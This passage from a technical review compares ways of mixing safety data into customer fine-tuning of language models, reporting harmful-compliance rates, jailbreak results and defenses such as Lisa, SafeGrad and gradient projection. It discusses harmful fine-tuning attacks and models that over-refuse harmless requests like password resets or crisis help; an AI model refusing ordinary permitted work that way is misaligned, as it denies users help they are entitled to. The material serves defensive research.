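times as much. That is 0.05 for a 5 percent share, 0.11 for 10 percent and 0.43 for 30 percent. The weight determines how strongly the safety data pulls on the model, while the number of distinct examples determines how many kinds of request it covers. A provider that sets only a percentage controls the two together.

### The first dose-response curve

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and tested how much safety data it needed. They trained the original LLaMA on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests came from people Anthropic had hired to provoke its models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals. A model trained on human ratings then scored the harmfulness of LLaMA's answers to new requests on a scale from 0 to 4.

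Bianchi and colleagues found that average harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, or 0.5 percent of the mix, and concluded that 500 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 4.8 percent, were enough to reduce it substantially. Because they measured an average score, their results can't be converted into harmful compliance rates. However, when they read the first 50 answers to malicious instructions from the model without safety data, they found 44 unsafe.

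Over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, or 9.1 percent of the mix, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Fifty prompts are too few to measure the rate precisely, but any customer would notice a problem this large.

The wording of the safety data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers had rewritten the original questions as commands, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained on the questions instead, the model followed harmful commands more often. A provider could therefore get more protection from varying the phrasing of its safety data than from doubling the amount.

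These amounts may not carry over to a provider's jobs, because LLaMA had no refusals to preserve. The customer data also stayed at 20,000 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from that of their percentage of the mix.

### Newer results and why they disagree

Experiments on models that already refuse harmful requests confirm that a small amount of good safety data can be enough, but the results of adding more vary between experiments.

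Fang and colleagues tried self-generated safety data at shares from 0 to 30 percent and found 10 percent best. Above that, harmful answers rose most clearly on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised with role-play and similar framings. As the share went from 10 percent to nearly 30, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent when the customer task was GSM8K, and from 0.62 to 4.54 percent when it was harder math problems. The researchers suggest that too much added data brings in noise and makes the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers less clear. Their theoretical bound doesn't predict this rise, since the part that depends on the share only shrinks as the share grows.

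Another possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that a larger share of safety data used up the scarce corrected examples and filled the remaining places with ordinary ones. The ordinary examples pull the tuned model back toward the behavior of the original Llama 3, which gave harmful answers on WildJailbreak 10.5 percent of the time. The corrected examples probably produced the unusually low rates at a 10 percent share, so adding mostly ordinary ones would move the rate back toward 10.5 percent. In that case the extra data would be undoing an improvement, but the model would still be no worse than the original.

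The choice of safety dataset can matter more than the amount added. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 customer examples. Each task had 6,861 to 10,240 customer examples, so they added roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per task. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three test sets and all seven tasks.

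| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected examples | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected examples | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Seventy to a hundred poorly verified examples were enough to nearly triple Llama 3's rate of harmful answers. Raising the proportion of BeaverTails data in the GSM8K job made safety even worse. Adding more Aegis data also increased harmful answers in some cases, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a narrow range of risks.

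To select examples, Zhang and colleagues have the model respond to each candidate request. They compare the model's internal activations for its own response with those for the dataset's refusal, and keep the examples where the refusal adds the most. This favors requests that the model would otherwise fulfill. In a simpler test, they put the same one-sentence refusal after every request. Examples with requests that the model had originally answered protected all three models better than examples with requests it had already refused. A hundred well-chosen examples may therefore be more useful than a thousand that repeat what the model already does.

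The right amount of safety data also depends on the customer's task. Random Aegis examples cut Llama 3's harmful answers from 16.5 to 1.8 percent after training on a pronoun task, but only from 28.5 to 21.8 percent after training on code. Testing only one of these tasks could not have identified a percentage that suits both. The format of the safety examples matters too. Examples that match the customer's format can be more effective at 1 percent than generic ones at 50 percent, as in the experiments by Eiras and colleagues.

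Read cautiously, these results suggest that a provider should start with a few hundred verified examples for a job of ordinary size and test before adding more. I have little confidence in any specific optimum between 1 and 10 percent.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Suppose the provider's safety data includes a dozen refusals of requests for stolen passwords, and no other example in the mix mentions a password. A model that refuses only to help steal passwords then has the same training loss as one that refuses every request containing the word "password". The customer may therefore end up with a chatbot that won't explain how to reset a password.

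*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this in terms of "refusal triggers", which are what remains of a harmful request after someone deletes the explicitly harmful words. For example, a request for an email that tricks a neighbor into revealing his bank password might leave "write an email to my neighbor about his bank". In the model's internal representations, harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to these triggers than the ones it answered were. One would expect this if the model had learned to refuse in response to the triggers, though closeness alone doesn't prove it.

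The wording of the refusals may strengthen the association between suspicious words and refusing. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), safety datasets often put the same stock sentence before every explanation, and the model learns to associate that sentence with superficial features of the prompts. If hundreds of examples begin "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model learns the opening easily, and almost any suspicious word can trigger it. Varying the openings, or beginning with the reason, would at least give the model a less uniform pattern to learn.

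The proportion of harmless data also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this effect in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers increased the harmful requests behind their safety data from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals, but kept the same number of general examples. The share of general examples fell from about 49 to 10.6 percent, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the old proportion reversed most of the increase. The developers tested over-refusal on only 34 prompts at this stage, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

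The customer's own examples can help keep the model from refusing harmless requests. A furniture shop's data probably includes helpful answers to questions about passwords, payments and sharp tools, while a set of math problems doesn't. In the GSM8K job, which used math problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the mixes that did most to reduce harmful answers generally also made the model refuse more harmless XSTest prompts.

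### Answering the look-alikes

The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with full answers. A model that refuses anything about passwords then has a high loss, because it gives the helpful answers a low probability.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this with disguised requests. They had two Llama models answer 5,000 harmful requests 64 times each, kept the requests that sometimes drew harmful answers, and trained on the hardest half, paired with the models' own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated the same examples with harmless requests in the same kind of disguise. The table gives the results on held-out prompts.

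| Model and training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Plus harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Harmful requests only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Plus harmless look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

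Adding the look-alikes removed more than half of the refusals of plain harmless requests and lowered safety by 2 to 3 points, but the models still refused far too often. These runs included no customer data, so refusals made up half of the training set even in the milder version. A customer job with a 5 percent share should do much less damage. A control model trained on ordinary requests refused plain harmless prompts about as often as the original model, so the safety data caused most of the problem rather than fine-tuning itself.

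The way Gupta and colleagues collected their look-alikes may explain part of the shortfall. They used the model's own answers and discarded any harmless request that it refused four times in a row, which was about 9 percent of them for the larger model. Those are the requests the model most needs to learn to answer, so a provider could have people write the missing answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes a similar fix for a model that kept refusing to advise people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Repeating carefully written crisis examples more often in the mix closed the remaining gap on a small test.

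Selecting the hardest harmful requests can also make a model refuse more harmless look-alikes. When Gupta and colleagues combined the look-alikes with a random half of the harmful requests instead of the hardest ones, the larger model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, but its refusal rate on look-alikes fell from 49.0 to 30.0 percent. A provider that chooses the examples its model finds hardest, as Zhang and colleagues do, should probably add more look-alikes to compensate.

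*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar tradeoff. Models trained on safety data alone fulfilled only 1.3 to 2.0 percent of harmful requests but refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless ones. Adding 100 harmless examples substantially reduced over-refusal, but compliance with harmful requests rose to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent. The tradeoff can be more favorable when the training examples clearly distinguish what to reject from what to accept. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) studied models that read documents containing useful and malicious instructions. A model trained only on malicious instructions rejected 92.8 percent of them but followed only 74.8 percent of the useful ones. When the training documents contained both kinds, the model rejected 91.2 percent of the malicious instructions and followed 89.5 percent of the useful ones.

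*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) recommends against adding general data. It reports results for DPO training on mixes containing 0 to 100 percent general preference data, and attacks succeeded more often with every mix that included any. These results don't really contradict the other studies, which also show harmful compliance rising when harmless data is added. The disagreement is about whether the rise is worth accepting, and judging that requires over-refusal rates as well as attack success rates. The paper's general data also wasn't chosen to resemble the harmful requests, so it was less likely to correct a misleading cue.

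For a provider that sells fine-tuning to ordinary businesses, a rise of 2 or 3 points on deliberately disguised requests seems a reasonable trade for a model that answers its users. The look-alikes count toward the safety share. If half the safety examples are refusals and half are answered look-alikes, a 5 percent share alongside 10,000 customer examples contains 263 of each.

### What happens to the task score

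Most studies find that small shares of safety data cause little or no loss on the customer's task. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the largest amount of safety data lowered the PIQA score from 79.65 to 79.33 and the BoolQ score from 77.16 to 77.09. Both tests measure general ability, because the customer's task in that study was general instruction following. Zhang and colleagues measured performance on the customer's tasks directly and report that it generally changed by no more than about 2 points. Llama 3 scored 66.2 percent on GSM8K both without safety data and with random Aegis examples.

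Most of the exceptions involve Mistral. Its GSM8K score fell from 54.4 to 50.3 percent with random BeaverTails examples and to 51.2 with selected ones. Fang and colleagues also saw their largest losses with Mistral, including the nine-point drop on the pronoun task. That drop was less than two points when they used the Aegis data instead of their own. A provider can't assume that a safety set that doesn't reduce one model's task performance will be harmless to another's.

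In the *DataRx* experiments, raising the learning rate generally improved task accuracy but did more damage to safety. If a provider lowers the learning rate to protect refusals, this may reduce the customer's accuracy more than adding a few hundred safety examples would. Good safety data might help honest customers by letting the provider allow higher learning rates.

Amazon has published the most detailed commercial figures, from a test of general data mixing that did not focus on safety data. Its China Applied Science team tuned Nova 2 Lite on 14,511 examples to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories, then tested it on 861 comments. AWS reports the scores as F1, which combines the fraction of assigned labels that are right with the fraction of correct labels the model finds.

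| Training data for Nova 2 Lite | F1 on customer comments | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Customer data only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 75% customer data, 25% Nova data | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Training on customer data alone raised F1 by about 17 points but lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam, by 28 points. With 25 percent Nova data, F1 rose by about 12 points and MMLU stayed almost level. The customer therefore gave up nearly a third of the F1 improvement to keep the model's general abilities. This is very useful to a company that wants the model to draft replies as well as sort comments, but a company that only needs sorting loses 5 points of F1 for no benefit.

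Amazon was testing its own product and reported no repeated runs, and the size of the 5-point loss is uncertain with only 861 comments. The MMLU drop may also overstate how much knowledge the model lost. A Qwen model trained on the same comments scored 0.4 percent on MMLU, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, because it had started to answer exam questions in the format of the comment task. Nova's fall to 0.47 may partly have a similar cause. The 25 percent share of Nova data is also several times any safety share a provider is likely to need, and Amazon trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA addition. The test shows that mixing can lower task performance, but it's a poor basis for predicting how much 5 percent safety data would lower it.

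### Extra compute and who pays for it

If the provider adds safety data to the full customer dataset, the number of training examples grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the safety data's share of the combined dataset. A 5 percent share means 5.3 percent more examples, a 25 percent share means a third more, and a 50 percent share means twice as many.

Training cost depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of examples, and safety examples are often short. If 10,000 customer examples average 500 tokens and 526 safety examples average 200, the safety data adds only about 2 percent more tokens. At the same average lengths, a minimum of 100 safety examples would add 80 percent to a job with 50 customer examples, but that is only 20,000 tokens per epoch, which is trivial for a provider.

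A provider that bills for the tokens in the customer's file, as Google Cloud does under its published formula, would pay for the added tokens itself. I think this is better because the amounts are small and a customer billed for examples it didn't choose and can't see has good reason to object to them. The provider can include the average cost in its price per token.

Adding safety data also reduces training on the customer's own data when the job has a fixed number of steps. The sample code from AWS runs for 50 steps with a batch size of 32, or 1,600 examples if each batch holds 32 of them. At a customer share of 70 percent, 1,120 of those examples come from the customer, 30 percent fewer than without safety data. This might explain some of the lost F1 in Amazon's test, if its two jobs ran for equally long. A provider that wants to protect task scores should lengthen the job so that it trains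 on as many customer examples as it would have without the safety data.

Preparing the data can cost more than training on it. To find hard requests, Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 answers per model and had three judges classify each answer. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only one answer per candidate. With either method, the provider does this work once for each base model and can reuse the results in every job. After training, mixing adds nothing to the cost of each request, unlike an extra moderation model or BackdoorAlign's 150-token secret prefix.

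### Customers whose task conflicts with refusals

Some customers, such as forums that train moderation models, need the model to handle material that the safety data trains it to avoid. AWS listed content standards and moderation among the uses of Nova Forge when it launched the service, and Reddit has used it to build a moderation model, according to thenote.app's summary of a VentureBeat story.

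A forum's training example that labels the comment "I know where you live" as a threat shares much of its vocabulary with the provider's examples of refusing to write threats, even though the two don't logically conflict. If this overlap leads the model to refuse to label 5 percent of the threats, the worst comments are the most likely to go unmoderated.

The forum's own data offers some protection here, since it contains thousands of alarming texts followed by useful answers. Rewriting the safety examples in the customer's format helps in other jobs but could do damage in this one, because the rewriting model might mistakenly turn a request for a threat into a comment for labeling and keep the refusal as the target. The provider should leave the safety requests for this customer in plain form, add correctly labeled harmful comments to the look-alikes, and measure refusals on the customer's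 own held-out examples. A moderation model's task score should count a refusal as an error, so that the problem shows up in a number the customer already watches.

A crisis helpline has a similar difficulty because its users constantly mention self-harm and should get careful answers. General safety data can easily interfere with this, as the wrongly refused question about a friend in crisis shows. Such a customer probably needs a larger share of look-alikes about self-harm, written by people who know the subject, rather than fewer safety examples overall.

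Safety data conflicts with the customer's goal when the customer wants the model to produce what the safety data trains it to refuse. A company that trains office workers to recognize phishing may want the model to write realistic phishing emails. If it uploads 5,000 of them and the provider spreads 526 refusals evenly over 44 categories, each category gets about 12 refusals. Those 12 are unlikely to outweigh 5,000 examples and stop the model from writing phishing emails. They may only make it unreliable, writing most of the emails but refusing a few. Adding hundreds more refusals would spoil the product the customer is paying for.

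The provider first has to decide whether this customer should have such a model, so no share of safety data solves this problem. If the customer should have it, the provider can drop the refusals for that category, which make up only about 2 percent of its safety examples, and keep those for malware, threats and other harms. If not, the provider should reject the upload instead of relying on a dozen refusals to outweigh it.

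## Combining the safety loss with the customer's loss

Adding safety examples to the customer's file is the simplest way to train on both datasets. A provider can also alternate between the datasets, or compute a separate gradient for each and remove the part of the customer's gradient that would weaken refusals. All three methods can use the same safety data, but they differ in how they handle training steps that improve the customer's task while making refusals less likely.

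### Joint training

Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the customer data and $L_s$ the average loss on the safety data. Joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

$$\min_\theta \; L_c(\theta) + \lambda L_s(\theta)$$

The gradient of the combined loss is $g_c + \lambda g_s$, where $g_c$ and $g_s$ are the gradients of the customer's loss and the safety loss. Safety mixing is joint training in which the safety share $r$ sets the weight, $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, so a 10 percent share gives a weight of 0.11. The provider can also set $\lambda$ directly by multiplying the loss on every safety example. With 100 safety examples and 10,000 customer examples, a multiplier of 11 gives the same weight as a 10 percent share, but the safety examples are far less varied. Both methods add little overhead because the training code needs only one combined gradient and no extra copy of the weights.

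As in the furniture shop's batch, the safety term has almost no effect until refusals begin to weaken. With $\lambda = 0.11$, $g_s$ must then grow to about nine times the size of the opposing part of the customer's gradient to cancel it. A larger $\lambda$ stops the weakening sooner but also gives the safety examples more influence over the model's other behavior.

The best weight therefore depends on how strongly the customer's data pushes against refusals, which the provider doesn't know in advance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math, database code, dialogue summaries and toxicity detection with a range of weights. For code, a fairly wide range gave a good task score without much loss of safety. For math the range was narrow, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges barely overlapped. (Their discussion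 treats the weight as applying to the task, while their formula applies it to safety, but the ranges differ either way.)

Mixing in safety data can also lose most of its benefit in long jobs. When the same researchers trained the model on math for 5 epochs, adding safety data lowered its harmful compliance rate from 7.6 to 4.5 percent. After 20 epochs, the rate was 13.5 percent with safety data and 14.5 percent without it. One possible reason is that the model had memorized the safety examples. Their loss would then stay low, and the safety term would have little effect on training, even as the model became more likely to fulfill other harmful requests.

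### Alternating training

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on the two datasets. In the basic version, the training code takes $K_1$ steps on the safety data, then $K_2$ steps on the customer data, and repeats the cycle. If the steps are small, one cycle moves the weights by about $-\eta(K_1 g_s + K_2 g_c)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The ratio $K_1/K_2$ then corresponds to $\lambda$, and a cycle of 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps resembles joint training with a 10 percent safety share. The approximation gets worse as the phases get longer, because the gradients change as the weights move.

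The researchers took the base version of Llama-2-7B, trained it to refuse with safe examples from BeaverTails, and then tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly from the SST2 sentiment task. Ten percent of the examples were harmful. They varied how they divided each cycle of 1,000 steps:

| Safety steps | Customer steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0% |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0% |
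| 100 | 900 | 48.4% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6% |

Even equal phases prevented only about a third of the damage. To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved between the end of one phase and the end of the next, which they called drift. Drift was smallest with 900 safety steps. They argue that a long customer phase moves the weights to values that suit only the customer's data, and a short safety phase can't move them back. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

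Taking more safety steps would reduce the drift but make every job slower. Lisa, which stands for "lazy safety alignment", limits the drift with a proximal term, a penalty on moving away from the weights where the current phase began:

$$\text{Safety phase:}\quad \tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; L_s(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Customer phase:}\quad w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; L_c(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

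The gradient of the penalty in the safety phase is $\mu(w - w_t)$, so it works like a spring that pulls harder the farther the weights move. The training code does the following:

1. Save a copy of the current weights.
2. Take 100 steps on the safety data while the penalty pulls toward the saved copy.
3. Replace the saved copy with the new weights.
4. Take 900 steps on the customer data while the penalty pulls toward the new copy.
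5. Return to the first step, for roughly 20 cycles in the main experiments.

Because the saved copy changes twice per cycle, the weights can still change a lot over a whole job. The job ends with a customer phase, so the customer gets a model whose last 900 training steps used no safety data.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions and with a large enough $\mu$, alternation with the penalty converges to a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel. Joint training with $\lambda = 1$ could stop at the same point. The proof therefore supports the claim that the penalty stabilizes alternation, but it gives no upper bound on harmful compliance.

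The next table gives their main results on SST2, with the fraction of harmful customer examples in the column headings.

| Method | Harmful answers, 0% | Harmful answers, 10% | Harmful answers, 30% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 34.6% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 95.3% |
| Joint training | 33.8% | 43.9% | 49.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 34.3% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
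| Lisa | 34.9% | 40.2% | 43.6% | 94.8% |
| Penalty without safety data | 31.4% | 32.3% | 34.1% | 87.0% |

Alternation alone did worse than simple mixing, so most of Lisa's advantage came from the penalty. Using the penalty without any safety data produced the safest models but lowered accuracy by about eight points. Lisa lowered accuracy by only half a point here, but on GSM8K it lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 22.1 to 17.9 percent. These results are weak evidence about honest customers, because clean SST2 data did no damage. The starting model also gave harmful answers about a third of the time, so it is a poor stand-in for a commercial model.

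#### Later tests of Lisa

Later studies mostly agree that Lisa is safer than ordinary fine-tuning when some of the data is harmful. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20 percent harmful data. On average, Lisa lowered the rate of harmful answers from 33.6 to 15.3 percent and the task score from 62.6 to 61.0. On GSM8K, Lisa's rate of harmful answers stayed below 9 percent even when a quarter of the data was harmful.

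Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report less favorable results in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. On SST2, Lisa's rate rose from 0.9 percent with clean data to 39.1 percent when 20 percent of the data was harmful. They argue that Lisa has no way to reduce the influence of harmful examples, so the provider would need to add safety data in proportion to a harmful fraction it doesn't know. The same objection applies to joint training.

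Lisa reduced harmful answers by about the same proportion in both studies, although the rates themselves differed. Both studies include a test of Llama-2-7B tuned on 1,000 SST2 examples, of which 20 percent were harmful. With Lisa, the rate of harmful answers was 22.9 percent in one study and 39.1 percent in the other, compared with 36.3 and 61.7 percent without a defense. That is a reduction of about 37 percent in each case, but no provider would want to release a model that still gives harmful answers this often.

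Estimates of the time and memory Lisa adds vary more. Huang and colleagues found that 1,000 steps took 8.3 percent longer than in ordinary training and needed about 3 GB more than the usual 48 GB of memory, mainly for the saved weights. Zhang and colleagues measured 21 percent more computing time. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies memory by time and reports 2.5 times the figure for ordinary training. Some of the difference may depend on whether the safety steps replace customer steps or are added to them. Huang and colleagues timed a fixed number of steps, which makes Lisa's overhead look small but gives the customer's data a tenth less training.

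### Gradient projection

Joint and alternating training both let the customer's data raise the safety loss and then try to lower it again. Gradient projection tries to prevent the rise at each step. If the training code moves the weights by $-\eta d$, a small step changes the safety loss by approximately

$$L_s(\theta - \eta d) - L_s(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_s \cdot d$$

The safety loss doesn't rise, to first order, as long as $g_s \cdot d \geq 0$. Among the directions that meet this condition, the best one for the customer is the one closest to the customer's own gradient:

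$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_c\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_s \cdot d \geq 0$$

If $g_c \cdot g_s \geq 0$, the customer's gradient already meets the condition and $d = g_c$. Otherwise the closest allowed direction lies on the boundary, where $g_s \cdot d = 0$. The shortest route from $g_c$ to that boundary runs along $g_s$, so $d = g_c + a g_s$ for some number $a$. Substituting this into $g_s \cdot d = 0$ gives $a = -(g_c \cdot g_s)/\lVert g_s\rVert^2$, and therefore

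$$d = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s$$

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with task gradient $g_c = (3, -1)$ and safety gradient $g_s = (0, 1)$. The task would benefit from raising the second weight, but this would also raise the safety loss. The product $g_c \cdot g_s$ is $-1$, so the gradients conflict, and projection gives

$$d = (3, -1) - \frac{-1}{1}(0, 1) = (3, 0)$$

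The task loss now falls by about $9\eta$ instead of $10\eta$, and the safety loss doesn't change. A joint sum with a weight of 0.11 would give $(3, -0.89)$ and still raise the safety loss by $0.89\eta$. A joint sum with a weight of 1 would give $(3, 0)$, the same as projection, but only because 1 is the right weight for this step. The table shows the change in the safety loss, in multiples of $\eta$, for this batch and two others with the same safety gradient.

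| Task gradient | Task only | Joint, $\lambda = 0.11$ | Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | +1 | +0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −5) | +5 | +4.89 | +4 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | −2 | −2.11 | −3 | −2 |

Projection amounts to joint training with a weight $a$ that the training code recalculates at every step. The size of the safety gradient $g_s$ doesn't matter, because halving it doubles $a$. A model that refuses reliably has a weak safety gradient, but projection still fully protects the direction of that gradient. In joint training with a fixed weight, the same gradient would have almost no effect.

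The provider has to compute the two gradients separately and hold both in memory. With LoRA, the second gradient takes up little space because it covers only the small added matrices. If the provider trains all the weights, the second gradient is as large as the model. The training code also has to process some safety data at every step.

(A provider could also require the safety loss to fall by a set amount instead of merely not rising. Nguyen and colleagues derive almost the same formula with such a minimum, although they apply it before the customer's job and to a different pair of losses.)

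### SafeGrad

SafeGrad draws one batch of customer data and one batch of safety data at every step. It projects the customer's gradient if the two gradients conflict, then adds the safety gradient with a weight of 1. In the two-weight example, the final direction is $(3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1)$, so the safety loss should fall.

Yi and colleagues' safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' output probabilities on the safety requests. The loss and its gradient are both zero at the start of the job, so projection begins only after the model has changed a little.

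Their main experiments used Google's Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 customer examples, most of them from SST2. All the methods that needed safety data used the same 100 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 requests from BeaverTails.

| Harmful customer data | No safety data | Joint training | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
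| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 44.5% | 4.2% |

Simple mixing did as well as SafeGrad when 5 percent of the data was harmful, but its protection weakened as the fraction rose, while SafeGrad's did not. SafeGrad's average rates were 2.9 percent for Llama-3-8B and 5.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Its average task accuracy was 93.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for ordinary training. Lisa did worse than simple mixing here, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found.

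Projection accounts for less of SafeGrad's advantage over mixing than the table suggests. With 100 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples, mixing gives the safety loss a weight of about 0.1, while SafeGrad gives it a weight of 1. The KL loss also matters. At 20 percent harmful data, models trained using SafeGrad with an ordinary cross-entropy loss gave harmful answers 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent with the KL loss. The main experiments don't include joint training with the KL loss and a weight of 1, a comparison that would show what projection adds.

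The gradient measurements suggest that projection does little when customers are honest. Yi and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. It was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At 0.02 the gradients don't conflict, so projection has nothing to remove. Even at −0.16, it removes a component only 16 percent as long as the customer's gradient, which helps explain why the task score hardly suffers.

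The choice of attack in these experiments also favored the defense, because the safety gradient came from data very much like the attack. The harmful customer examples, the safety examples and the test requests all came from versions of BeaverTails. The main table has no row for clean customer data, and neither of the study's two metrics measures over-refusal.

SafeGrad with the KL loss used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training and 14.4 for SafeGrad with the cross-entropy loss. Much of the increase comes from running the original model to get its probabilities. A provider that uses LoRA can get them by switching off the added matrices in the model it is training. This avoids storing a second model in memory but still requires the extra computation.

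### Removing a whole set of safety directions

Zhang and colleagues propose a version of projection called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). It relies on three claims about safety gradients, which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They first claim that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. The gradient for each weight matrix is also a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. In Llama, the ten strongest patterns accounted for 85 percent of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45 percent for math and 35 percent for code. Results for the other two models were similar.

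The second claim is that safety gradients and task gradients usually conflict, even when the customer data is harmless. For math and code, the cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed near zero during training and often fell below it. This disagrees with the finding by Yi and colleagues that clean data causes no conflict. Both sets of measurements may be right, because the two teams used different tasks and safety losses, and an average near zero can include many steps with small conflicts.

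The third claim is that a single safety example is enough to find the main directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions from one example overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch.

This concentration may partly reflect short, repetitive safety examples, and might not hold for longer and more varied ones. Each token adds at most one independent pattern to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short request with a two-sentence refusal can produce only a few dozen. Refusals also resemble one another much more than solutions to math problems do.

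At each step, SPF does the following:

1. It computes the customer's gradient on 64 examples and the safety gradient on one fixed example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a short refusal.
2. If the two gradients don't conflict, it uses the customer's gradient unchanged.
3. If they conflict, it takes the $k$ strongest directions $U$ from the safety gradient of each weight matrix, with $k$ around 10, and removes everything in the customer's gradient $G_c$ that lies along them:

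$$G = G_c - U U^\top G_c$$

Unlike SafeGrad, SPF never trains on the refusal. It uses the safety example only to determine which parts of the customer's gradient to discard. SPF removes more than the basic formula in one respect, because it blocks all movement along the chosen directions, including movement that would help safety. But the customer's gradient can still conflict with the weaker patterns outside the top $k$, so the first-order guarantee is only approximate.

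The table shows harmful compliance rates before tuning, after ordinary tuning and after tuning with SPF. The harmful dataset consists of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Customer data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5%, SPF 1.9% | 23.6% → 98.5%, SPF 24.0% | 12.1% → 98.8%, SPF 12.4% |
| Math | 1.5% → 7.6%, SPF 0.0% | 23.6% → 29.4%, SPF 1.8% | 12.1% → 14.5%, SPF 0.3% |
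| Code | 1.5% → 28.5%, SPF 0.0% | 23.6% → 34.5%, SPF 4.2% | 12.1% → 21.8%, SPF 1.5% |

Task scores with SPF were within half a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models tuned on code against several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. On Llama, AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the strongest jailbreaks, succeeded 36.6 percent of the time against the original model, 100 percent after ordinary tuning and 12.9 percent after tuning with SPF.

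These results are surprisingly good. Training Mistral on math problems while filtering its gradients against one refusal made it much safer than it was before. The researchers attribute this to SPF blocking the steps that would weaken refusals and keeping those that happen to strengthen them, so safety can improve over time. They may be right, but a model that had just become quicker to refuse would produce the same numbers, and they didn't measure over-refusal. The paper also reports Qwen's rate after five epochs of ordinary tuning on code as 21.8 percent in one place and 27.0 percent in another.

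They prove that the customer's training still converges and takes at most $r/(r-k)$ times as long, where $r$ is the number of rows in a weight matrix. With 4,096 rows and $k = 10$, this is a slowdown of about 0.2 percent. But the proof assumes that the $k$ removed directions are random and unrelated to the customer's gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. In the experiments, math accuracy fell noticeably when $k$ was 100 or more.

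### What projection doesn't guarantee

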